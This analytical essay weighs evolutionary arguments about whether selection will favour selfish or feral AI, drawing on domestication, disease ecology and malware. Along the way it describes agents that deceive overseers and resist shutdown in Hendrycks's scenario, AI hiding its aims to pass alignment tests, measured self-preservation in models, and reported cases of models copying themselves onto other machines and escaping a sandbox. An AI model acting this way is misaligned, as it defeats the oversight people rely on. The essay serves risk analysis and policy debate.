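Browsers and AI models don't reproduce by themselves, but Hendrycks answers that inheritance only requires later versions to resemble earlier ones. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* supports this with simulations in which a population evolves by natural selection although its members never reproduce. bturtel adds in *Darwin's LLMs* that AI can undergo selection even if it depends on people to copy it, just as parasites depend on their hosts. These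 are good answers, but they show only that some kind of selection can act on AI, not which traits it will favour.

Hendrycks argues that natural selection will favour dangerous AIs, and illustrates this with a story about companies that use AI agents. At first, employees check everything the agents do. After months without a mistake, checking looks like a waste of money, so the companies stop. They start to give the agents vague goals, bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Some companies tell their agent never to break the law, while others tell theirs not to get caught. An agent with the weaker rule has more options, so it usually does better, and competitors copy it. Agents that are awkward to switch off also tend to last longer. As a result, dishonest agents spread even though nobody in the story wants them.

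Hendrycks thinks competition has already made AI less safe. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. The neural networks that replaced such programs are far more capable, but nobody fully understands how they work. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but weaker evidence that they will accept deceptive AI, because customers often benefit from a program that nobody understands but seldom from one that lies to them.

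The story also includes little about what happens to agents that get caught. As an invented example, suppose agents that hide their mistakes win 10 per cent more customers each year than honest ones, but tests expose 15 per cent of them and their owners withdraw those. For every copy that an honest agent leaves, a dishonest one leaves 1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935, so dishonest agents become rarer. If tests expose only 5 per cent, the conditions for natural selection still hold, but the figure is 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045 and dishonest agents slowly take over.

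### What "selfish" means

Hendrycks defines selfish behaviour as behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others. It doesn't require selfish intent. Male lions, for example, know nothing about genes, but they often kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. A gene that made lions care for all cubs equally would soon disappear.

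By this definition, an AI that takes over someone's job often acts selfishly, even if it has no concept of humans. The same is true of a chatbot so charming that its users would be outraged if anyone deleted it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument more briefly, adds the example of an AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand.

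The broad definition makes the conclusion easier to reach but less alarming. A spreadsheet that replaces bookkeepers is selfish in this sense. Hendrycks points out that a selfish agent need not seek power or even preserve itself, since it might spread its information best by sharing resources with its offspring or sacrificing itself for its relatives. So even if selection favours selfish AI, someone still has to show that the traits that spread will include deceit and a desire for power, and not just low cost and an appealing manner.

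Cooperation is also common in nature. Vampire bats, for example, feed hungry members of their group with regurgitated blood. Hendrycks considers four ways in which cooperation arises and doubts that any of them would make AI kind to people:

- **Reciprocity:** animals help those who can return the favour, but humans may have little to offer an AI that is far more capable. People seldom cooperate with ravens, for the same reason.
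- **Kinship:** a gene for helping relatives can spread if the benefit to them, multiplied by how closely related they are, exceeds the cost to the helper. Hendrycks states this rule the wrong way round, but his conclusion holds, because humans and AI are not related at all.
- **Competition between groups:** cooperative groups can beat uncooperative ones, but groups made up only of AIs might beat groups that include humans. Chimpanzees are helpful within their own troop and vicious towards others.
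- **Moral reasoning:** this would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs act on them.

He gives good reasons not to expect kindness by default. But dogs are gentle with people mainly because breeders wanted gentle dogs and chose which ones had puppies, and that is not one of the four.

### Domesticated AI

In their reply, *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), Boudry and his fellow philosopher Simon Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions. They object that those conditions are only a minimum, and that a population can meet them and still evolve very differently from wild animals. Their central example is dogs.

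To describe the differences, they use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of Darwinian spaces. Each evolving population is a point in a space, and each dimension measures one way its evolution can resemble the textbook case. One dimension is how accurate copying is, and another is how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Most computer viruses are far from the textbook case because they copy themselves without mutating. Empires are too, because they grow at different rates but have no clear offspring.

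Boudry and Friederich think AI development is also a long way from textbook natural selection:

| | Textbook natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| New variants | Mostly small, undirected changes | Often deliberate changes, including complete redesigns |
| Inheritance | From parents | From any system whose methods other developers can borrow |
| What decides which variants reproduce | Survival and mating, with nobody planning the result | People who decide what to develop, release and buy |

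The last difference matters most to them. Domestication is selection in which people decide which variants reproduce. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most of them choose their own mates. Animals that escape human control and breed on their own become feral. Boudry and Friederich argue that existing AI is domesticated because people decide which systems to develop and release. For example, GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild.

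They accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" partway through. To show that it applies to AI, he uses Lewontin's minimal definition, which includes selective breeding. To show that it produces selfishness, he relies on animals such as lions and cuckoos, which evolved without anyone choosing the parents. But under Lewontin's definition, natural selection has favoured meek dogs, because owners often kill aggressive ones or stop them from breeding. The cataract argument made the same mistake with the word "natural".

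Hendrycks anticipated this objection. He says he ignores the difference between natural and artificial selection because developers have little real choice. If a company has to match its rivals to survive, then competition determines what is selected, even if people at the company formally make the decisions.

He is right that people can be in control in name only. A dairy farmer who has to sell at the market price can't afford to keep cows that give little milk. But competition makes him select cows for how much milk they give, not for how well they escape. Competitive pressure leads to selfish AI only if selfish AI wins customers, or if customers can't tell it from unselfish AI.

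Domestication doesn't guarantee safety either. People have bred some dogs to fight, and Boudry and Friederich note that an army could select AI systems for lethality while keeping full control of their reproduction.

### Does competition make products more dangerous?

Boudry and Friederich use aviation to show that competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and careless ones lose money. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious failures in the airline's security, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, despite early predictions that competing companies would neglect safety.

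Airlines have unusually strong reasons to be safe, though. A crash kills the airline's own customers, everyone hears about it, and investigators can usually find the cause. AI makers would face less pressure if their systems harmed people other than their customers, or did harm that nobody noticed for years. Boudry and Friederich also acknowledge that AI has many more uses than a reactor, so regulators have to anticipate many more kinds of failure, and that engineers understand it less well.

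They answer that breeders selected for traits for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. Selection isn't blind just because the breeder doesn't understand how a trait works. But they also mention potato varieties that were unexpectedly poisonous, which shows that breeders can get a trait they would never have chosen.

Boudry's 2026 essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* cites the writer Will Rinehart, who argues that AI companies now compete to make their models better aligned. Newer models do score better on alignment tests, which is some evidence that domestication is working. But selecting for good scores may partly produce models that are good at taking the tests.

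An AI that understood what its developers were looking for might also hide its real aims to pass their tests. Boudry and Friederich reply that only an AI with selfish aims would do this, so deception doesn't explain where the selfishness came from, which is what Hendrycks has to explain. For natural selection to be the cause, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. This is a good reply to Hendrycks, but it doesn't show that AI is safe. An AI could acquire bad aims from human writing or flawed training, and tests that it can recognise would then fail to remove them. Boudry and Friederich admit that if deceptive AI caused a catastrophe, it would be a small consolation that natural selection was not to blame.

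### Breeders, ecosystems and Tierra

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry accept much of this distinction in their 2026 *PNAS* paper on evolvable AI, whose abstract The Living Library reproduces. In what they call breeder scenarios, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In ecosystem scenarios, selection arises from an open environment and people gradually lose control. They think current research could lead from the first to the second. In another essay, Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry quotes their warning that evolvable AI might become dangerous long before it is as intelligent as people, much as viruses are dangerous without having any intelligence.

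Tierra, one of their examples of an ecosystem, is a simulated world that the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. It contains short computer programs that copy themselves, with occasional errors, and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody specifies what they should evolve into. Parasites soon evolved. These were even shorter programs that had lost their copying instructions and used their neighbours' instead. Other programs then evolved ways to exploit the parasites. According to Boudry, similar digital worlds have also produced deception and arms races.

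Tierra shows that selfish behaviour can evolve in software without anyone designing it. It is not evidence about how likely such evolution is to start by accident, because Ray deliberately gave his programs everything they needed to evolve and ran them in an isolated virtual computer.

### Who sets the scores in the Darwin Gödel Machine?

Müller and his co-authors also point to a newer system that, in their view, brings AI development closer to an ecosystem. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a program that improves itself by rewriting its own code. It works as follows:

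1. The system starts with an archive containing one coding agent, which is a language model together with the tools and instructions it uses to write software.
2. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that have high scores and few offspring.
3. The parent reads the records of its own attempts at programming problems, proposes an improvement and edits a copy of its code to produce a child.
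4. The system tests the child and adds it to the archive if it works and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

Boudry objects that people chose both tests, and so still decided which agents did well and reproduced. The details support him, since the agents could not change the rules for picking parents or keeping offspring, and the underlying language model stayed the same throughout. The agents also ran in isolated environments under human supervision. The process was therefore a form of breeding, even though the agents designed their own offspring.

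Researchers have since made more of the process adjustable. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes newer systems that can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) surveys systems in which the tasks and the feedback adapt along with the agents. People still start these systems and can stop them. But if the feedback changes too, it is less clear that people are choosing what counts as success, as Boudry's argument requires.

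### Many users and many selectors

Müller and his co-authors also object that Boudry and Friederich imagine AI under central control. They think selection among AI systems resembles ecology more than farming. Once a developer publishes a model, anyone can copy and modify it, so thousands of companies, hobbyists and criminals influence which versions spread. Even if the developer selects for obedience, a social media platform may then select for holding people's attention, and an attacker for getting past security filters.

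Boudry answers that domestication has nearly always happened without a central plan, as when thousands of medieval farmers shaped crops and dogs. He adds that if users want different things, AI should evolve in many directions, as dog breeds did, which makes it less likely that all AI will become selfish. A criminal who selects AI for theft is still a breeder, and the harm comes from the criminal's aims, just as harm from cigarettes comes from companies that design them to be addictive.

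He is right that having many breeders is not the same as having none. But his argument about variety works only for traits on which users disagree. Dog owners wanted hunters, herders and lapdogs. AI users also have different purposes, but nearly all want a system that is good at its job. If greater ability brought some unwanted trait, thousands of independent users could all push AI towards that trait without any of them wanting it.

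### Selecting for capability

Müller and his co-authors fear this kind of side effect. Breeders usually selected animals and plants for traits such as milk or colour, which made little difference to whether people could control them. But developers select AI for intelligence, which is largely what lets people control other animals.

Animal breeders have a formula for how much selecting for one trait changes another. They call the change a correlated response:

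CR = *i* × *h*(x) × *h*(y) × *r* × *σ*(y)

Here x is the trait the breeder selects for and y is the other trait. The selection intensity, *i*, is the number of standard deviations by which the chosen parents' average for trait x exceeds the mean of the whole herd. It is 1 when the breeder uses roughly the best 38 per cent. The heritability of a trait, *h*², is the share of the variation in it that comes from inherited differences, and *h* is the square root of that share. The genetic correlation, *r*, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far the genes that raise one trait also raise the other. The standard deviation of trait y is *σ*(y).

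Suppose that *i* is 1, both heritabilities are 0.5 and *r* is 0.4. Then

CR = 1 × √0.5 × √0.5 × 0.4 × *σ*(y) = 0.2 *σ*(y)

Trait y therefore rises by 0.2 standard deviations per generation, although nobody is selecting for it. If nothing else changes, after ten generations it has risen by two standard deviations, and the average animal has more of it than about 98 per cent of the original herd. If *r* is −0.4, the trait falls at the same rate, and if *r* is zero, it does not change.

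If x is an AI's capability and y is its resistance to human control, Müller and his co-authors in effect expect *r* to be positive. Nobody knows the size of *r* for AI, or even its sign. The formula also comes from biology, and AI has no exact counterpart to heritability. The example shows only that a modest correlation could have a large effect after several generations, and that a negative one would make more capable AI easier to control.

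Boudry in effect proposes that *r* is zero. He thinks a desire to dominate can come only from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. He notes that chess programs have improved for decades without becoming harder to control, but these programs consider only the board, so they are weak evidence about more capable systems.

Boudry's answer is also about AI's goals, but greater capability could weaken human control even if those goals stayed the same. An agent that resists shutdown one time in a hundred goes from a nuisance to a serious problem if it becomes able to outwit the people trying to stop it.

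Breeders can select directly against a side effect they dislike, and AI developers try to do the same. Google's Gemini 4 Argon showed self-preservation far less often than the older Gemini 3.1 Pro, so resistance need not rise from one model to the next. But we can't infer *r* from this comparison, because Google was presumably also training against such behaviour. Müller and colleagues reply that there is a trade-off between AI's usefulness and its controllability. If they are right, developers will have to give up some usefulness to limit resistance, and competition will make that harder.

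Boudry accepts that developers will probably have to judge complex AI by its behaviour, but he points out that breeders judged animals by outward traits until very recently. The comparison leaves out that an AI, unlike a dairy cow, might perform better because it has worked out that it is being measured.

### Faster than natural selection

Boudry and Friederich treat borrowed methods and deliberate design as reasons to think AI evolution is not very Darwinian. Müller and his co-authors find the same features alarming. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains that bacteria can become resistant to antibiotics by picking up genes from unrelated bacteria, without waiting for the right mutation. An AI might similarly work out which abilities it needs to survive, then find the code for them. Steels called the potential speed of AI evolution "deeply alarming" in a press release from the HUN-REN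 Centre for Ecological Research.

Both sides can be right, because a process can become less Darwinian without becoming safer. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three kinds of evolution mathematically. In Darwinian evolution, individuals keep the behaviour they inherit, and selection alone changes the population. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they learn. In agent-directed evolution, they generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. When learning works well enough, the agent-directed population adapts fastest and the Darwinian one slowest.

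In the model, every individual chooses one of two actions, and the environment decides which action succeeds in each generation. The population grows fastest in the long run if the share of individuals choosing each action equals the probability that it succeeds. Suppose one action succeeds 70 per cent of the time, so the ideal split is 70 to 30, but the agents use a faulty test that gives the best score to an even split. By the formula in the paper, a population that splits evenly loses

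0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.08

from its growth rate, which makes it grow about 8 per cent less per generation than it could. Testing more variants only brings the agents to the wrong answer sooner, while their scores keep improving. Lo and Zhao find that natural selection can eventually correct the error, because it acts on real results, but this may take a long time. In the real world, it would also correct towards whatever spreads best, which may not be what people want.

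Boudry and Friederich suggest that very intelligent AIs would plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. They may well be right, but such planning would protect people only if the AIs' standard for improvement included human interests.

### What if AI goes feral?

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that truly Darwinian competition between advanced AIs would be a grave danger. If AIs copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money, the ones that resisted being switched off would leave more copies. Boudry thinks some AI will probably go feral one day, by accident or because someone releases it deliberately.

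It is less clear how quickly AI would become dangerous. Boudry expects selfishness to require thousands of generations, which would take dogs a very long time. But an AI that copied itself every ten minutes would go through 10,000 generations in about ten weeks. Copies of a large model would spread more slowly, since each one needs expensive hardware.

A feral AI would also start with the traits that people had given it. A reader of Boudry's essay made this point about feral dogs, which have never become wolves again and are still more likely to lick people than bite them. This is mildly reassuring, but it depends on what people had selected for. A feral agent might stay fairly gentle for a while if it descended from a helpful assistant, but it might not if it descended from a hacking tool. *Getting Back to Nature*, a biological review, warns that domestication "is not always a one-way process"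 and often leaves organisms less able to survive in the wild. An AI that depended on its owner to pay for electricity might have the same difficulty.

Trying to destroy feral AI could leave behind the copies that are hardest to destroy. Müller and his co-authors compare this to antibiotics, which kill vulnerable bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. Unless a control measure catches every copy, it selects for copies that can evade it. Boudry accepts this but expects defenders to keep pace, as they have with computer viruses.

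The main disagreement is therefore about how close AI is to this point. In their original paper, Müller and his co-authors asked whether a "Wuhan moment", an event like the start of the COVID pandemic, was approaching. Boudry objected that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for millions of years, whereas AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues replied that they had instead meant that scientists knew how such a virus could reach people, and that stricter rules could have made that less likely. They added that AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments, which is not yet evolution but could allow it to begin.

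The selection that both sides fear requires more than copying. The copies would also have to vary, pass on their differences and compete over many generations without people choosing among them. But an AI that can copy itself without permission is harder to keep domesticated, because domestication means controlling reproduction. Müller and his co-authors want that control to be absolute.

### Measuring whether an AI can evolve

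A regulator who wanted to enforce such control would have to know which systems it should cover. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to *PNAS*, argue that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems is useful but too vague to enforce. Besides asking how capable a model is, they want regulators to ask: "Can this system become a lineage?" They list five properties to check. The Darwin Gödel Machine has most of them:

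| Property | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|
| Creates new copies or versions by itself | Yes, within the experiment |
| Passes changes on to later versions | Yes, children inherit their parent's code |
| Produces variation | Yes, each parent makes a new change |
| Faces selection | Yes, through tests that people chose |
| Can act on the outside world | Very little, because it runs in isolation |

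Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep a family tree for each one, recording changes to its instructions, memory, tools and training. If a dangerous trait appeared, investigators could trace which other agents had inherited it. Before release, a developer would have to show that the agent could not rent computing power or deploy itself without permission, that people could revoke every variant, and that the agent still shut down on request in unfamiliar conditions.

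These requirements are sensible, and a regulator could check them without deciding whether Hendrycks or Boudry is right. But they are mostly yes-or-no rules, and Rana and Singh don't say how much variation or how many generations to allow, so the measurable thresholds they call for still have to be worked out. Their list also treats a test score and survival in the wild as the same kind of selection pressure. By Boudry and Friederich's account, the difference between the two determines whether evolution produces something more like a domesticated animal or a parasite, so an assessment should also record who or what determines which systems survive.

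## The argument that rivals in nature reach a balance

Boudry expects that if an AI went feral, copying itself and changing while nobody controlled which copies survived, people would face a long arms race with no final winner. Parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, he argues, and predators rarely kill off all their prey. Computer viruses, which he considers the closest thing to feral AI, have spread for decades without a truly catastrophic result. He thinks feral AI could threaten humanity's existence only if it improved itself so quickly that a slight lead became a permanent victory before anyone could respond.

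Stuart Russell draws a darker lesson from nature, which he calls the gorilla problem. Gorillas are far stronger than people, but people are more intelligent, so the gorillas' survival now depends on what people decide. People cleared forests for farmland and hunted for meat without needing to hate gorillas, and the gorillas couldn't stop them. Russell fears that a more intelligent AI could leave humanity in the same position.

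Boudry and Friederich answer that natural selection shaped both humans and gorillas, so the history of the two species is a poor guide to a machine that natural selection didn't shape. This is a reasonable reply about existing AI, but a feral AI would be evolving by natural selection, so any reassurance about it has to come from the balance argument.

### What ecologists think of the balance of nature

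Herodotus thought predators don't eat all their prey because the gods gave predators fewer young. Simberloff (2014), in *The “Balance of Nature”*, traces the idea from Herodotus to modern ecology, where hardly anyone still defends it. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, asked in about 1855 what "balance" could mean when locusts strip whole regions bare. The zoologist Charles Elton wrote in 1930 that the balance of nature "does not exist, and perhaps never has existed", because wild animal numbers are always rising and falling irregularly. Ecologists now mostly consider the phrase too vague to test, since someone can still say that nature as a whole is in balance when a population crashes or vanishes.

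Ecologists have, however, studied many checks on particular species. As a population grows, food runs short and growth slows. A predator that eats only one kind of prey starves when that prey becomes scarce, which gives the surviving prey time to recover. A species scattered over many places can die out in one and recolonize it from another.

Laboratory experiments have shown that these checks can fail. In the 1930s the Russian biologist Georgy Gause put a predatory microbe called *Didinium* into tubes with its prey, *Paramecium*. The predators ate all the prey and then starved. When Gause added sediment in which the prey could hide, the predators still starved, but some of the prey outlived them. In 1958 the American entomologist Carl Huffaker got a similar result with two kinds of mite living on oranges. In simple arrangements the predatory mites wiped out their prey and then died. The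 two species lasted through three cycles of growth and collapse only after he spread out the oranges and added barriers that slowed the predators down.

### When an outbreak runs out of hosts

For diseases, there is a more exact account of why the host often survives. Suppose that a sick animal infects each healthy one at a rate of *β* per day, and that sick animals recover or die at a rate of *γ* per day. Among *N* healthy animals, the first case infects *βN* others a day for an average of 1/*γ* days. The total number it infects is

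*R*₀ = *βN* ÷ *γ*

The outbreak can grow only if this number is above 1, so *N* has to be greater than the host threshold:

*N* = *γ* ÷ *β* = rate of leaving infection ÷ transmission rate

If *γ* is 0.1 and *β* is 0.001, the threshold is 0.1 ÷ 0.001 = 100 hosts. In a herd of 500, the first case infects five others. Once deaths and immunity have left fewer than 100 animals that can still catch the disease, each case infects less than one other animal on average, and the outbreak fades while some of the herd is still alive.

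In *Experimental evidence of a pathogen invasion threshold*, Dallas, Krkošek and Drake (2018) tested the theory that a pathogen spreads only above a threshold density of hosts. They exposed 90 small populations of water fleas to a fungus. The fungus did not spread at 20 or 40 fleas per litre, and infections rose suddenly between 80 and 160. The sparsest tubes held only one or two fleas, so the lack of spread there isn't surprising, but the sudden rise is what the theory predicts. Dallas and his colleagues acknowledge that evidence for thresholds in the wild is limited.

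The threshold may help explain the best evidence in Boudry's favour. *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness*, a paper about a contagious cancer in Tasmanian devils, reports that no disease confined to one host species was known to have driven that species completely extinct.

But the protection disappears if infection doesn't depend on crowding. Animals look for mates even when few are left, so a sexually transmitted disease can keep spreading in a sparse population. Tasmanian devils pass on their cancer by biting, which they often do when mating. Suppose a sick animal infects 0.3 others a day, however many there are. With *γ* still at 0.1, the first case infects three others in a herd of 500 or a herd of 20, so there is no safe herd size. Borremans, Reijniers and colleagues (2017) simulated a virus in African mice under both assumptions in *The shape of the contact–density function matters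 when modelling parasite transmission*. When contact did not depend on density, a virus that stayed infectious for 30 days or more almost always established itself, even in small populations.

Such diseases are not rare. *Frequency‐dependent transmission of Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans in eastern newts* reports that a fungus that kills salamanders spreads among newts at about the same rate whatever their density, and that each infected newt passes it to about 4.9 others. *Pathogens, Social Networks, and the Paradox of Transmission Scaling* finds that data on a range of human infections are also roughly consistent with spread that doesn't depend on population size.

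The protection also disappears when the disease can persist in another species. McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan (2024), in *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions*, explain that a species which tolerates an infection can keep passing it to a vulnerable one, even when very few of the latter remain. Suppose each vulnerable animal has a 1 per cent chance per day of catching the disease from the tolerant species. After a year, only 2.6 per cent (0.99³⁶⁵) have escaped infection, whether the herd began with 50 animals or 50,000.

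### Rabbits and the myxoma virus

Boudry adds that viruses often become less lethal. A reader commenting on his essay explained that a dead host can't infect anyone, so a germ that depends on one species does better if it does less harm. The reader expected an AI that depended on people to face the same pressure.

The best-known test of this idea began in 1950, when Australian scientists released the myxoma virus to control European rabbits. The virus causes little more than a swelling on the skin in its South American host, a different kind of rabbit, but it killed more than 99 per cent of the European rabbits it infected. By a common estimate, Australia's rabbit population fell from 600 million to 100 million in two years.

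Milder strains then took over. Mosquitoes pick up the virus from sores on a rabbit's skin, so a rabbit that stays alive and covered in sores longer infects more mosquitoes. The original strain killed rabbits within 13 days. The strains that became most common killed 70 to 95 per cent of ordinary rabbits, but took 17 to 28 days to do it. The mildest strains remained less common because rabbits recovered from them sooner and had less virus in their skin.

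The rabbits were evolving too. The virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues caught young wild rabbits in one district after successive outbreaks and infected them with the same strain each time. The death rate fell from about 90 per cent to about 26 per cent over seven outbreaks. Mild strains spread less well among these more resistant rabbits, and the virus became more dangerous again. By the 1990s some strains killed laboratory rabbits, whose ancestors had never been exposed to the disease, about as reliably as the original had.

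Boudry is right that this contest had no final winner, and Australia still has many rabbits. But the virus never became harmless, and the rabbit population fell by five-sixths in the first two years. It recovered partly because rabbits can breed at a few months old, whereas four human generations take about a century. A stalemate with similar losses among humans would be the worst disaster in human history, even if it didn't cause extinction.

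### Parasites that evolve without restraint

Dependence on a host does not always lead to restraint. *Cooperation, competition and enforcement in transposon evolution* (Davies, Ågren and Foster, 2026) models transposons, stretches of DNA that copy themselves within an animal's or plant's genome. They exist only there, so one might expect natural selection to favour those that spare their host.

Whether it does depends on who benefits from the copying. In the model, selection favours faster copying as long as

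*rB* > *C*

where *B* is the benefit, here one extra copy, *r* is the chance that the extra copy is the transposon's own, and *C* is the cost to the transposon of damaging the genome it lives in. At a copying rate of *u* per generation, the cost is about 2*u*. If a transposon copies only itself, *r* is 1, so faster copying pays until *u* reaches one-half, a rate that in most of their simulations would kill off the host population first. If 50 transposons share the same copying machinery, *r* is 1/50, and faster copying stops paying when *u* reaches 1/100.

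Each transposon received the whole benefit of an extra copy, while sexual reproduction soon spread the damage over the rest of the population. Transposons that copied only themselves therefore evolved to copy faster and faster until they and their hosts died out. Davies and his colleagues tried making the transposons more harmful and adding other parasites that exploited them, but neither was enough to save the hosts. Only hosts that actively suppressed the transposons survived.

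These results come from a model, but real genomes are full of both transposons and defences against them. *Arms races between selfish genetic elements and their host defence in termites* describes old families of transposons that have become nearly harmless to termites, while new ones start invasions that the termites suppress in turn. This is the kind of endless contest Boudry has in mind, and it lasts because the termites keep defending themselves.

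A feral AI could resemble a transposon that copies only itself. A copy that took over more computers would gain all the extra computing power, while any damage to the internet would affect every copy. Unlike a piece of DNA, a very capable AI might foresee this damage and hold back, but it would also need a way to stop less careful copies from outgrowing it.

### What happens when the rivals have just met

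Biologists who argue that rivals coexist are mostly thinking of species that have lived together for a very long time, but people and feral AI would be new to each other. A 2026 TechRadar headline, *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, suggests a closer comparison.

The chytrid fungus, which attacks the skin of amphibians, has caused more than 70 extinctions and endangered about 500 other species, the worst known loss of species to a disease. McCallum and his colleagues report that it came from the Korean peninsula and that the trade in amphibians spread it around the world over the past century. Tolerant frogs and tadpoles carry the fungus in ponds and streams, so it persists even as the vulnerable frogs become rare. Some species now show signs of recovery.

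Animals that already know an invader, or something like it, usually do much better:

| Newcomer | Where its victims were new to it | Where they were not |
|---|---|---|
| White-nose fungus in bats | Several North American species have disappeared from whole areas since 2006 | European bats have lived with it for thousands of years |
| Cats, rats and other predators that people introduced | They contributed to 142 extinctions of birds, mammals and reptiles, many of them on islands | Mainland animals that evolved with similar predators have lost far fewer species |
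| Humans | 72 per cent of the genera of large mammals died out in North America, 83 per cent in South America and 88 per cent in Australia | About 20 per cent died out in Africa, where humans evolved |

The ecologist Tim Doherty and his colleagues counted the 142 extinctions in 2016 and calculated that they made up 58 per cent of all modern extinctions in those three groups. The figures for large mammals cover animals heavier than about 44 kilograms. A changing climate probably contributed to many of those losses, though researchers still argue about how much, but it does not easily explain why Africa lost so few of its large mammals.

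People could drive large mammals to extinction without intending to or even noticing. Suppose a population of 10,000 giant ground sloths can grow by at most 3 per cent a year and hunters kill 5 per cent. The population then shrinks by about 2 per cent a year, too slowly for anyone to notice from one season to the next, and is gone in under 500 years. Scarcity didn't protect the sloths, because the hunters lived mainly on other food and could kill a sloth whenever they came across one.

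In a footnote, Boudry mentions these extinctions as an exception, describing them as a contest between one uniquely intelligent species with advanced technology and several large, dumb animals. But that is the comparison Russell is worried about. If the balance argument fails in the one case where a species became far more intelligent than its rivals, it offers little reassurance about an AI far more intelligent than people.

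Other evidence about newcomers is more encouraging. The biologist Mark Williamson's rule of thumb is that only about one introduced species in ten establishes itself in the wild, and only about one in ten of those becomes a pest, though the rates for birds and mammals are much higher. One review that McCallum and his colleagues cite attributed only 31 of 833 known extinctions to disease, less than 4 per cent. They think this is an undercount, since evidence of a disease usually disappears with its victims. Two species of rat vanished from Christmas Island soon after black rats arrived in 1899, and scientists can link their loss to a parasite only because museums had specimens from before and after the black rats came.

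### The pairs that nobody sees

Most new arrivals fail, and a few are disastrous. Nature still looks stable partly because pairs of species that can't live together don't stay around for anyone to study. The same survivorship bias that affects nature's safety record can have an enormous effect here.

Suppose that one new pairing of predator and prey forms every year. Nine in ten end in the prey's extinction after 100 years, and one in ten lasts for a million years. A biologist who counted all the pairs alive at one time would find about 90 heading for extinction and about 100,000 stable ones. More than 99.9 per cent of the pairs would look balanced, although 90 per cent of new pairings end in extinction.

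The real proportions are unknown, but when Boudry says that predators rarely kill off all their prey, he is describing the pairs that a biologist would find. The biologists Paul Ehrlich and L. C. Birch made fun of a similar inference in 1967. As Simberloff recounts, they described people who notice that existing species have never fallen to zero and conclude that something must be keeping their numbers in balance. Every existing species has avoided extinction so far, whether or not anything was protecting it.

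### Which conditions would hold for feral AI?

The cases suggest four conditions that make coexistence more likely: a shared evolutionary history, similar speed of adaptation, an attacker that depends on its victim, and defenders about as capable as the attacker.

Humans and feral AI would have no shared evolutionary history. But people would have one advantage over the frogs, because they would probably have built the feral system's ancestors. Defenders could study copies of the original model for weaknesses, at least until its descendants had changed too much.

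Comparing generations also makes people look slower to adapt than they are, because they can respond without evolving. They can repair software and disconnect machines, but they have to do it in time. In January 2003 a program called Slammer infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable computers within about ten minutes. Microsoft had published a repair six months earlier, but many owners had not installed it. Boudry says that defenders catch up long before every computer in the world is infected. That was true even then, because most computers were not vulnerable to Slammer, but it had spread through the vulnerable ones before anybody could react.

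Slammer picked its targets at random, so it would have spread more slowly if fewer computers had been vulnerable, much like a disease that depends on crowding. An AI agent could instead search for the remaining vulnerable computers, as animals search for mates, so scarcity would protect them much less. A feral AI might also survive on old servers that nobody maintains, as a disease survives in tolerant frogs, and return to the rest of the internet each time people removed it from there.

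The condition that helps most at present is AI's dependence on people. Computers need electricity, repairs and new chips, and people still supply nearly all of these, so an AI that destroyed humanity would soon stop running. But a feral AI's host would be computers, so selection for sparing the host would protect data centres more directly than people. People's indirect protection would weaken if robots and other AI systems took over running power stations and chip factories. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models how human and AI populations might affect each other's growth. The model includes how accurately people can target harmful AI and how well AI can restore itself without help, both of which the paper describes as hard to estimate.

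A stalemate would also mean that feral AI never went away. People have eradicated only two infectious diseases, smallpox in humans and rinderpest in cattle. *Scientists' Warning on the Rapid Evolution of Parasites in the Anthropocene* (2026) notes that parasites of farm animals have readily become resistant to drugs.

### What malware shows

The hardest condition to judge is whether defenders would be as capable as the attacker. Boudry's evidence is malware (computer viruses and other harmful programs), which he calls a natural experiment running since the 1980s. Some of these programs alter their own code to avoid detection, but they have never taken over the internet.

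In the forty-year stalemate over malware, human programmers have written nearly all the attacks, and human programmers of similar ability have defended against them. Most criminals also want money, so they need victims who can still pay. Ordinary malware does not generate a new kind of attack when the old one stops working. We would expect the same stalemate whether or not a highly capable AI could win, so it is almost no evidence on that question.

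Newer systems can do some things that ordinary malware can't. Müller and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which language models broke into other computers by themselves and copied themselves there without authorisation. A reader of Boudry's later essay described a reported incident outside any such experiment, in which an agent running on OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face over a weekend, with nobody directing it. Neither case involved evolution, and a single intrusion is far less than a takeover.

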